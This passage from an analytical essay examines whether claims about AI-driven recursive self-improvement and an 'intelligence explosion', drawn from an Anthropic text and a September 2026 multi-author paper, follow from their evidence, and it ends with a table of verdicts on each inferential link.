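Anthropic's line 5 is compatible with these outcomes, because it makes the pace depend on the supply of computing power "or" on how fast the systems found efficiencies. If the supply is fixed, the pace depends entirely on those efficiencies, and Cunningham and colleagues are trying to work out whether the systems would keep finding them.

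### The September paper by Hinton, Bengio and others

The paper by Chan and colleagues followed on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, who also co-wrote Anthropic's June text. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the company researchers signed in a personal capacity.

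Clark's June definition of recursive self-improvement depends on whether AI systems do all the work, while the September definition of an intelligence explosion depends on whether years of AI progress are compressed into months or less. Either could happen without the other. Fully automated research might be slow if computing power were scarce, and people with very good AI assistants might compress years of progress into months without giving up control of the research. Evidence for one therefore can't be used as evidence for the other without a further premise.

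Two weeks earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had used "intelligence explosion" to mean AI capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues' definition is far easier to satisfy. The loosest usage is in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. If any contribution by AI to its own development counts, that moment has already passed.

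The September definition also depends on how long the advances would normally take. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. Three years of progress is therefore about five doublings at the old pace and nine at the new one. Anyone checking whether an explosion has begun has to choose one pace and keep to it.

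In GovAI's summary of the paper, Chan and colleagues keep to their definition when they argue that automation could speed up progress. They estimate that it could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on leading AI systems. They then write that "we might rapidly obtain superintelligent AI systems", and several of the dangers they later describe come from such systems. This claim is about how intelligent the systems would be, and it doesn't follow from a definition based on speed. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, three years' progress in three months would add 42 points, but nobody knows what score would count as superintelligence.

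Because they write "might", they are adding a premise that needs its own evidence, not equivocating. Some of the other dangers they mention don't depend on that premise, since fast progress well short of superintelligence could lead to cyberattacks and sudden job losses.

Chan and colleagues also restate Anthropic's 26% as work that AI systems are "completing" with only high-level supervision. Leading a project and completing it can be different things. A Korean news report on the paper, 정's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (2026), describes the figure as the share of tasks that AI finished by itself while people only supervised.

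### Verdict on each link

| Link | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes most of the merged code, so it speeds up engineering | Bridged by evidence | Staff correct Claude less often and report large gains, though the size of the gain is uncertain |
| Claude carries out specified experiments well, so it can do research in the broader sense | Unbridged | The next-step test used moments when people had chosen badly, and agents failed on both unpublished questions |
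| Claude leads 26% of the work, so AI progress is faster in proportion | Unbridged | A share of the work is not a rate of progress, and delays move to the parts that people still do |
| Work is faster, so acceleration will compound | Unbridged | The only rough estimate falls short of the threshold, but plausible changes to its numbers would reverse the result |
| "Recursive self-improvement" in lines 4 and 5 | Same meaning | Both lines are about systems that develop their successors fully autonomously |
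| Years of progress in months, so superintelligence | Unbridged | The definition sets a speed, not a level of intelligence |
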